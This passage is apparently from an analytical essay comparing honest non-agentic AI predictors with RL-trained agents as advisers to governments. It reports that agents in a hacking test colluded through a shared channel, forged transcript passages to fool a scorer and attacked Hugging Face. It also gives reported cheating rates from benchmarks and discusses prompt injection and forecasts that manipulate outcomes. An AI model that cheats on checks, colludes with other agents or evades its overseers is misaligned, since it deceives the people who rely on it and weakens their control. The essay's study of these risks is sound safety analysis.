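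This remedy could bias a forecasting tier's predictions. If a health ministry asked how likely a supplier's AI agents were to conceal a fault, a model trained on millions of invented stories about honest AI might put the chance too low. Developers could leave the stories out and have analysts avoid prompts that cast the model as an assistant, since the test measured only how the assistant character behaves. That protects the forecasts but depends on every user writing careful prompts.

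Scientist AI is supposed to avoid taking on characters from its training data by treating a story about a scheming machine as a record that somebody told that story. Bengio and colleagues argue that the resulting predictor could contain models of malicious agents without being one. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, an honest predictor would raise its estimate of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation explains misbehaviour that serves no assigned goal, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. If so, a developer who only left out reinforcement learning would still get some of this behaviour. Nobody will know whether treating stories as records would prevent it until somebody trains a predictor that way.

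### What agents trained for results do

Base models must be judged against the agents that governments would otherwise consult. The worst known case involving such agents is the break-in at Hugging Face. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

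METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent reacted to finding the channel with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, so they looked for ways to fake a proper solution. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have just submitted their flags.

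One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small forged passages. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

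Bengio argues that agents rewarded for results have reason to communicate and cooperate whenever their goals overlap. The long pursuit of the scorer fits this argument. The delight at finding company seems more likely to have been learned from human writing, so both of his sources of hidden goals, reward and imitation, may have played a part. A base model would have had no score to pursue, but it would also have been of little use on the test, which is the usual difficulty with comparing predictors and agents.

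The break-in is weak evidence of how a typical agent behaves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat, based on 25 scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four companies use reinforcement learning, so that alone can't explain the nearly eightyfold difference between the lowest and highest rates. How each company applies it, or what else the company does in training, must matter a great deal.

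Other tests also find large differences between models, though the level of cheating varies from test to test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Gray Swan had put the same Claude model at 4.1%. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 models with access to tools.

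The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in hacking tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the rate at 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs each. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between cheating and ability, and concludes that training techniques have a substantial influence.

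These results weaken the case for the tier. If careful training can bring cheating below 1%, a government that wants trustworthy advice might do better to choose its agent carefully than to wait for a predictor. But an agent that cheated at a rate of 0.8%, independently each time, would still have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 such situations. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's own view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

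The tests also count only detectable cheating, such as copying an answer key, and not a forecast that the model has slightly skewed. Asking the model may not help, because when AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A low cheating rate is some evidence that an agent gives honest advice, but a government would be extrapolating a long way from it.

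### Turning a forecast into an action

The objection about building agents applies even if the predictor is what its designers hope for, with no characters, no goals and good probabilities. A short program, like the scaffold that places the fund's best trade, can still turn it into an agent by choosing the action *a* that maximises P(goal | *a*), the probability of a stated goal given that action.

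Suppose the pension fund's goal is for all its money to be safe at the end of the year. If the bank has a 16.4% chance of failing, leaving the deposits there gives the fund about an 84% chance of meeting that goal. If withdrawing the money over three months gives a 93% chance and withdrawing it all today gives 99%, the program withdraws everything today.

But the fund is a large depositor, and its sudden exit might start a run that destroys the bank. Bengio described a remedy in his April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. The program can request the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. The table gives invented figures for two wordings of a safety goal in this case.

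| Action | Money is safe | Money is safe and the bank survives | Money is safe and the fund has not caused a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the deposits | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Withdraw over three months | 93% | 80% | 90% |
| Withdraw everything today | 99% | 45% | 61% |

With no safety goal, the agent withdraws the fund's deposits today. If the goal requires the bank to survive, the agent leaves the deposits alone, and if it only requires the fund to avoid causing a failure, the agent withdraws them gradually. The predictor contains the same information about banks in every case, so the agent's behavior depends on how someone worded the goal.

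The rule also needs probabilities that reflect what an action would cause. Funds that suddenly empty an account have often heard bad news about the bank, so sudden withdrawals and bank failures go together in the historical record. A base model that continues a document about such a withdrawal will tend to reproduce that pattern, even if this fund has a different reason for withdrawing. Bengio and colleagues address this with interventional questions, which fix the action and set aside the reasons people usually have for taking it. They include this feature so that the predictor can estimate the consequences of its own answers, but it would also make Scientist AI a better core for an agent than a base model is.

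To handle longer tasks, the program carries out one action, records the result and queries the predictor again. Planning ahead is harder because ten steps with 20 possible actions each allow about ten trillion plans, far too many to score. A practical scaffold therefore needs a second component to suggest promising plans. *AI Safety* describes such an arrangement, in which an agentic scaffold might propose installing a software patch and the predictor estimates what would happen.

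Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 study of oracles, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough planning tool would tend to recommend turning itself into an agent. He considered a tool that has to find the best plan for reaching some goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be far more capable than the rest. He concluded that, for almost any goal, the best plan is to make the tool an agent that pursues it. The plan might not propose this openly, and might just have people consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

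One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that keeps running. The reply was that the tool can suggest building an agent and then stop. Another exchange ended with a participant admitting that it's easy to construct a toy case where the argument works, but much harder to say how far it applies to real systems.

Armstrong's argument that a tool could lead people to turn it into an agent doesn't require the tool to have a motive, though he described it as having one. If the fund's table included a row for handing the account to an automatic trading system built on the predictor, and the predictor gave that option a 99.5% chance of keeping the money safe, the rule would select it because that is the highest number in the table. Whether this happens depends on who or what lists the actions. Staff who draft four options can leave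 that one out, but a program that searches freely for plans may well find it.

### Whether acting on a forecast makes the forecaster an agent

The 2025 Scientist AI paper contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only learns from observations. Critics answered that they could easily train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. Anyone who then plays the top-graded move every turn has a chess program, even though the model itself hasn't changed. One critic went further, arguing that any system becomes an agent if people plan to act on its advice.

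Defenders of the design replied that agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about certain results, even when people are trying to prevent them. For example, a parent who wants to lose a game to a child can play whichever move a classifier grades lowest. The classifier's grades stay the same, and the parent loses. A system that was trying to win, and knew the parent's plan, would give its best move the lowest grade. An oracle's answers depend on what is true, and people who respond to them differently get different results, so people stay in control.

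This seems right as far as it goes, and it refutes the claim that an adviser becomes an agent just because someone acts on its advice. The critics had two better points. One is that many people would use an oracle very directly, for instance by asking it what code to put into a robot and then installing that code. In such cases, the user is free to respond differently only in theory.

The other point is that agency is useful, so a developer who avoids it may need a larger model or longer training to reach the same level of ability. If larger models are more likely to develop goals by accident, the developer could lose some of the safety gained by choosing a safer kind of training. Nobody in the exchange knew how large this effect would be, and one critic doubted that anyone could find out without experiments.

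The two sides ended fairly close. The critics accepted that some kinds of training push models away from agency. One defender accepted that a scaffold that acts, observes the results and asks again could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as long reinforcement learning does, but was much less worried about a predictor that writes a plan for people to carry out.

### Bengio's agent, and agency in readable code

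Bengio has moved towards the critics on this question. He told Wiblin that his presentations had focused on predictors without goals, which could serve as safe oracles, and that he could have explained the idea better. He said that people want agents and are building them, and that asking an honest predictor which actions would achieve a goal yields a policy, or rule for acting. He also said he had found a modified way to train such a predictor that would keep the same kind of guarantees.

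The paper that Bengio and colleagues published three months later contains no such result. They note in the abstract that the guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system. They leave safety arguments for agentic scaffolds to future work, and warn that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would break consequence invariance. The published evidence therefore does not yet establish that Bengio's agent would be safe.

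The researchers reply that any agency a system needs can be put in explicit scaffolding code that people audit, or in human procedures outside the software, while the predictor stays honest. Nobody would then have to guess what goals are encoded in a network's weights.

A scaffold built around a predictor would be much easier to audit, because its goal would be a sentence in the program. An auditor could read that sentence and the list of permitted actions in a minute. By contrast, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over several visits, working out what the Hugging Face attackers were after. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts, spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and depended heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

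The design may also help against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. According to Gray Swan's figures in Fakti, such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against a model from Nvidia. Scientist AI would record "ignore previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote rather than as a command to follow.

But an auditor can't tell from the goal alone which action the program will take, because that depends on the predictor's estimates, which come from a network as opaque as any other. The goal's meaning also depends on the predictor. An auditor can read the words "the fund has not caused a failure" without knowing how the predictor will apply them to a bank already in trouble.

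Searching for the best action also magnifies the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the scaffold scores 1,000 actions that all have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest score will be about 66%, and the scaffold will choose the action that the predictor overrated most. Similarly, if the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of harmful actions, a search that tries 1,000 of them will find about ten that get through.

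This weakens the reasoning behind the safety bound, which assumes that a catastrophe requires many errors and that these are unlikely to line up by chance. A scaffold that searches for high-scoring plans can line them up by choosing, at each step, an action that the guardrail misjudges, even if no part of the predictor is dishonest. Conservative thresholds and a short list of options would help, but both make the agent less capable, and companies have commercial reasons to relax them.

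The code is also unlikely to remain simple, because something has to propose the actions, and the obvious choice is another trained model. Bengio and colleagues say that any learned component that chooses which tools to use should be judged by whether it improves the predictor's accuracy, whatever its effect on the world. That rule is sensible for looking up a bank's accounts. But it's hard to see how it could train a component to run a hospital or trade shares well, because success in those jobs means having the right effects on the world. A developer who rewarded the component for those effects would be doing reinforcement learning again, on a smaller model alongside the honest predictor.

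### What each version of the ask still buys

A model snapshot from before heavy reinforcement learning avoids the pressure that drove agents to attack Hugging Face for clues about a scorer, but it can still imitate characters from its training text. Analysts can limit this imitation by writing prompts that resemble statistical records more than opinion columns, and by checking whether the forecast changes when they change the prompt's supposed author.

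Snapshots would be at least as valuable for research. Gray Swan and AISI test agents, so we can't tell from their figures how much misbehaviour a company's reinforcement learning added. Researchers with access to both a snapshot from before that training and the agent trained from it could test each with Tice and colleagues' questions. The test would cost very little to run, and its results would help determine whether the larger requests are worth making. It would be safer for laboratories to host the snapshots and log the queries than to release the weights, since anyone with the weights could build a scaffold around them.

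A purpose-built predictor offers more, because sorting its data might also remove the characters. But it would also work very well as the core of an agent, and LawZero intends to use it that way. Funders who want an adviser should therefore make that a condition of funding, for example by requiring that the model answer questions about options people have drafted and that nobody connect it to a program that searches for plans or carries them out. These conditions would prevent most of the problems with scaffolds, though officials who always approved the top-ranked option would gradually come to act as the scaffold themselves.

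The mandate is the most vulnerable to this objection. If a regulator required banks to use non-agentic models, a bank could buy a certified predictor and quickly build a trading program around it. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the whole system, for example by specifying which actions software may take without a person's approval. Such a rule would be useful whatever model the system used. With it in place, also requiring a predictor would mainly guard against slanted advice, which is the fault regulators would find hardest to detect.

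## Forecasts that change the events they forecast

A predictor affects the world even if nobody has built it into an agent, because people act on its forecasts. That is the purpose of high-stakes advice, but it makes the forecast one of the causes of the outcome.

Suppose a central bank publishes the predictor's estimate of the chance of a run on a certain bank this month. If the estimate is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 20%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw and the true chance is 97%. Two forecasts, 20% and 97%, are therefore self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct after people have read them.

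Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. A correct forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), so the two forecasts score

0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029.

A predictor trained to improve its score on live events would therefore do better by forecasting the run, because publishing the forecast would make it come true.

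Its track record would not reveal the problem. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If the central bank published a 97% chance of a run for each of 100 banks like this one, about 97 would suffer runs, and if it published 20% for each, about 20 would. Both sets of forecasts would be calibrated, but the first would come with about 77 more runs.

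Something similar already happens in medicine. If a model gives a patient little chance of surviving and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death makes the model look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues warn in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that accuracy does not prevent this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, reports that self-fulfilling forecasts in resuscitation decisions have directly affected patients' survival.

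### When the honest answer scores worse, or doesn't exist

In the bank example, the better-scoring forecast is at least true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a false forecast can score better than a true one. Suppose the chance of a run is always 20% plus half the published figure. The only self-consistent forecast is 40%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the central bank publishes 0%, the chance of a run falls to 20% and the expected score improves to 0.20. Training on live results would then favour a forecast of 0% when the real chance is 20%. The paper also proves that every scoring rule of the usual kind, designed to reward honest forecasts, fails to do so in some such case.

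Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more prompts the government to rescue the bank, which cuts the chance of a run to 5%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 80%. Any number the central bank publishes will then be wrong. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this kind of reason. Later economists proved that at least one forecast will stay correct after publication if small changes in the forecast have only small effects, but a rescue that starts at a threshold doesn't meet that condition.

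*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always be calibrated, however strongly the forecasts affect events. In the rescue example, the central bank could publish 49.9% three times out of five and 50% the rest of the time. Half of the banks would then suffer runs, so an auditor who rounded to the nearest per cent would judge the forecasts calibrated. But they would be useless for telling one bank from another. Perdomo concludes that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

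### Scoring only the answers nobody read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" that would be safe even with a system that manipulates readers when doing so increases its reward. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the system shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer. If the chance of a bank run would be 30% with no published forecast, the system answers 30%, and it gains nothing by starting a panic.

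But that answer is wrong once people read it, because publishing a forecast of 30% calms depositors and lowers the true chance to 20%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A company's profit after a published forecast was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error on unpublished forecasts fell to zero during training, but its error on published forecasts did not.

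The design also needs real cases in which nobody reads the answer. A government would sometimes have to go without a forecast about a possible war, and wars are so rare that few answers would be scored. Officials also couldn't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer was hidden, because the first would learn to account for the second's effects. If several companies sold forecasts about the same bank, someone might always be reading one of them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the system's planning model. Users would then always get an answer, but its quality would depend on how well the system modeled a world in which nobody read it.

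Bengio and colleagues borrowed this remedy for Scientist AI in 2025. One critic replied that a predictor used this way can only describe a world without it, where nobody uses its forecasts and its chips and staff are doing something else. Heitzig (2026) similarly objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so the premise is false from the start.

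How much a forecast changes the event depends on what is being forecast. The electricity a data centre uses might conceivably change which days are wet next spring, but it will hardly change the probability of rain. A published forecast of a bank run, however, may be the largest single cause of the run.

### Training on the past and asking about publication

Scientist AI removes the incentive to make forecasts come true by training only on past records, which its forecasts can't affect. No forecast can change whether a bank failed in 2008, for example. This property is called consequence invariance. Base models share this advantage, so on this point both are clearly safer than an agent rewarded whenever its live forecasts come true.

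But training on the past doesn't determine which forecast to publish. LawZero replies to the critic that users can ask the predictor separately about the effects of releasing a forecast. In the bank example, the central bank could ask what would happen after each possible announcement.

| What the central bank publishes | Predicted chance of a run |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% |
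| 97% | 97% |

These answers describe the real world, including the effect of the forecast, so they meet the objection in principle. The scaffold then searches for a figure that matches its own prediction, and finds two, 20% and 97%. Bengio and colleagues want it to choose between them by a written, auditable rule, such as taking the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no figure matches, it can publish the one that comes closest.

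Whoever writes the rule now makes the choice instead of the network. Few people would object to publishing 20% here, but in an election a rule for choosing between two self-consistent forecasts could decide who wins. Depositors who learn that the central bank always publishes the most reassuring figure it can defend may also stop being reassured by it, and the table would then be out of date. Any such table is hard to get right to begin with, because past records contain little evidence of how the public reacts to a machine it believes is almost always right.

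Removing the incentive to influence outcomes may also not be enough. On old data, a model that states what is likely gives the same answers as one that chooses whichever forecast will prove accurate once published, so training on that data doesn't distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues would reply that nothing in training favours the second kind. That reply is weaker for a predictor made by retraining an existing model, which may already have learned to influence outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) tested this in a toy environment and found that removing the incentive reduced this behaviour more slowly and less completely than making two predictors compete, with one's gain in accuracy counting as the other's loss.

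The predictor will also influence the records used to train later versions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) notes that training data probably already include events that predictive models have affected. If one version's forecasts start several bank runs, the next version will learn from those runs that such banks are fragile.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig would avoid the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. In the simplest version, the set is a range. It starts at 30%, the chance of a run if nobody publishes anything. If people read 30%, the chance becomes 20%, so the range grows to include 20%. If they read 20%, the chance stays at 20%, so the process stops and the oracle reports "20% to 30%". If the starting chance were 55%, the same steps would give "55% to 97%".

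The range must be correct however people interpret it. Depositors might read "20% to 30%" as 25%, or as "at least 20%", and the resulting chance of a run must still fall within the range. The bank calculation assumes that depositors' reaction to a range is never stronger or weaker than their reactions to the individual figures in it would be.

One drawback of "20% to 30%" is that it leaves out the possibility of a panic at 97%. Heitzig offers a wider version that covers every self-consistent forecast, but here it gives "20% to 97%", which is of little use to a depositor and might itself cause alarm. Somebody still has to choose between the two versions, but they can choose once, before knowing which bank is involved.

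Heitzig's example is a startup with a 40% chance of success if the oracle publishes no forecast. If the oracle published a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90%, the chance would become the published figure. Without the restriction to a single range, the narrow rule gives everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. The wide rule gives 10% to 90%. For either answer, the oracle must estimate how people would react to many sets of figures that it will never publish, so nobody can check those estimates against events.

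### Separate forecasts for each decision

Officials can often avoid the problem by requesting a separate forecast for each decision they might take. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures under several levels of emissions. In the rescue example, where no single figure was correct, the predictor could report a 5% chance of a run with a rescue and an 80% chance without one. Both figures stay correct whatever the government decides after reading them.

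*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that for this to work, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the decision. A forecast of Covid cases with and without social distancing meets this condition if distancing is the only thing the forecast changes. The original bank run example does not, because the forecast affects the outcome through depositors' withdrawals, and a forecast of the chance of a run if depositors withdraw is not worth asking for.

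Live scoring remains a problem even when the condition holds, because only the forecast for the option that officials choose can be checked against what happens. If the results of a rescue were hard to predict, a predictor could improve its score by exaggerating the danger so that the government chose an option that was easier to forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail here. The two competing predictors in *Joint Scoring Rules* would have no incentive to steer the decision, and neither would a predictor trained only on past records.

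### Which advice is affected

Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those whose answer alone can make an unlikely outcome likely. Bank runs are the clearest case, and wars can be another. If a trusted predictor gives a 60% chance that one country will attack its neighbour, the neighbour may mobilise, which may lead the first country to attack. Election forecasts affect who votes. Epidemic forecasts tend to work the other way, since a frightening one leads people to take precautions that make it wrong. An official would usually welcome that error, but a predictor scored on live results would be penalised for it.

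Weather and materials science are hardly affected, because publishing a forecast doesn't change tomorrow's rain, how high a river will rise, the melting point of an alloy or whether a compound conducts electricity at a given temperature. The problem arises in these fields when the outcome depends on how people respond to the forecast. A forecast of how many people will drown in a flood can change that number by getting people out of their houses, and a forecast of which research project will succeed can affect the result because funders may back the favourite.

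The size of the audience also matters. A small pension fund that privately asks about its bank can treat the answer as an ordinary forecast. But if the same predictor advises hundreds of large depositors, its private answers could start a run as easily as a published forecast could. A tier built around one trusted model would therefore face this problem more often than a market with many independent forecasters. Its users can take forecasts about rain or alloys as they stand, but for banks, wars and elections they should ask for the effects of each possible announcement or decision.

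## The objection that the tier would fall behind

An official has little use for an honest forecast if an agent can provide a much more accurate one. Critics expect predictors to fall further behind agents, because companies put more of their effort into agents every year. If that happens, officials will stop consulting the predictor-only tier, so it won't protect anyone.

### Gwern's argument that tools lose to agents

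The pseudonymous writer Gwern gives the best-known statement of the objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern responds to Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps by arguing that agents will be more capable than tools and will outcompete them in the market.

Tools lose to agents in the market because they wait for people. If human approval takes half the time needed for each order, improving a trading program can at most double its speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that customers want results more than advice. Laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but Gwern expects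 buyers to choose agents unless the agents are considerably worse than tools.

The argument about ability is that an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. When acting does help, the agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose banks fail whenever their capital falls below a certain level. A learner needs roughly a hundred random examples to locate that level to within 1% of the possible range. If it can choose which bank to inspect next, it needs only seven, because each inspection can halve the remaining range.

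Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict moves in human games, which made it as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions no human game had reached.

Predictors can gain some of this advantage too. Gwern counts attention, the mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, as a kind of action, but base models learn to use attention purely by predicting the next token. The argument is also only about what the two systems can do, and an agent that can match a tool's forecast may still report a different one.

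The larger weakness for this dispute is that the seven-question learner needs to be able to inspect any bank it likes. Nobody can arrange for a bank with exactly 3% capital to exist, or run 2008 again with a different rescue. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* uses a similar point to explain why AI has been slow to master ordinary computer use. It is easy to check whether an agent has bought something online, but a thousand agents can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page the way they can on identical copies of a piece of software. Wars and bank runs are even harder to practise on, so learning by acting should help agents much more with code and mathematics than with forecasts of world events.

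### What has driven progress since GPT-4

Gwern was right about the market. The data company Scale AI said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). That figure covers one supplier's own work and does not measure computing. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel 2026) describes more than 35 companies that build practice environments for agents. These environments include copies of websites, which often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

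OpenAI also tried scaling up pretraining. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, but the company soon retired it, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Its successor, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone.

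Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 fit this account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models, which is their average next-token penalty on text held back from training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

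Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they are almost three years apart. An advice tier built on snapshots of OpenAI's base models would have barely improved in that time, except with GPT-4.5, while the company's reasoning models became able to solve olympiad problems. Since GPT-5.3, however, the base models have been improving quickly again.

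Pachocki himself argues that pretraining creates a model's intelligence and that prompting, fine-tuning and RL mostly draw it out, which favours the tier. Defenders of predictors likewise argue that prediction provides most of a model's capability. Pachocki's best evidence is that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to the base model that scored about 0.76.

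The evidence is suggestive, but the model that produced the mathematics had also been through post-training. Mowshowitz notes that everything at OpenAI was improving at once, which makes it hard to credit the base model. The scores also come from OpenAI's internal codebase, so they measure how well the models predict code rather than events such as wars or bank failures. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity.

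The two accounts are compatible. A strong base model makes later training more effective, but without that training users can't access much of the model's ability. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a coding model with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL. The tier's supporters can therefore say that a predictor contains most of the intelligence, but they still have to show that users can access it.

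### How much computing goes to reinforcement learning

Leading laboratories rarely publish how they divide their computing, so most figures are estimates or come from smaller companies. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that RL was still a small part of the training cost of o1 and o3. By contrast, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the company, which makes coding software, spent more computing on post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model. Singh (2026), in *The Base Model is Dead*, cites a figure for the Chinese company Xiaomi from an interview with the head of its AI laboratory.

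| Model | Computing for post-training, compared with pretraining | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | Around 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Xiaomi's MiMo | Roughly 100% | Interview cited by Singh |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Statement by Cursor |

Composer shows how far a specialist can go, but it isn't typical, since Cursor cares mainly about one skill. Cursor says an even higher share of the computing for the later Composer 2.5, 85%, went to "additional training and RL". That includes more next-token training on an existing open model, so the figure isn't for RL alone.

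Even an exact split for one model would leave out most of the compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of released models. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the rest went to RL experiments.

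In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how much compute a developer should devote to RL. They pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. When compute is limited, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little on a weak model. The best share for RL then rises with the compute budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

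If frontier models followed the same pattern, most of the money would still go to pretraining, which a predictor can use in full. But the share going to RL was still rising at the largest scale tested, and frontier models are more than a thousand times larger. A smaller experiment with mathematics found similar links between pretraining and later gains from RL, but did not test for the best split between the two.

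### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A tier without RL gives up less capability if RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for roughly this view of RL in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with RL-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The RL-trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models matched or beat them with many attempts.

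An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of a set of hard problems on a single attempt. Given 100 attempts at each, it will solve about 87% of the problems. Suppose RL then raises the chance to 90% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 54%, but the score on 100 attempts falls from 87% to 60%.

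*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) went further and drew stronger reasoning from base models with no extra training. The method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescales the results, which favours answers the model already considers likely. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, raising them to the fourth power and rescaling increases the first to 61%. On some tests of mathematics and coding, this brought base models close to their RL-trained versions. The method uses more computing per answer, and it strengthens the model's preferred answer whether or not that answer is correct.

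Other results from 2025 suggest the opposite. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues continued RL for much longer than usual, and their model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Two more studies from that year, which Shen and colleagues summarise, found that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones, and that on some problems a model fails for a long time and then suddenly succeeds.

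The chess experiment helps reconcile these findings because researchers could see the probability the model gave every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. In the larger models, success within 16 attempts hardly changed, even as first-attempt success kept rising. Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL amounts to raising the model's pre-RL probabilities to a power, as in Karan and Du's method. The formula captured the average trend but fitted individual positions poorly.

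Two other papers from the summer of 2026 accept that ordinary RL often fails to extend what a model can solve, and propose remedies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training can settle on a wrong approach and abandon the right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to problems that a model never solves. These give RL nothing to reward, so the model needs outside help before it can learn from them.

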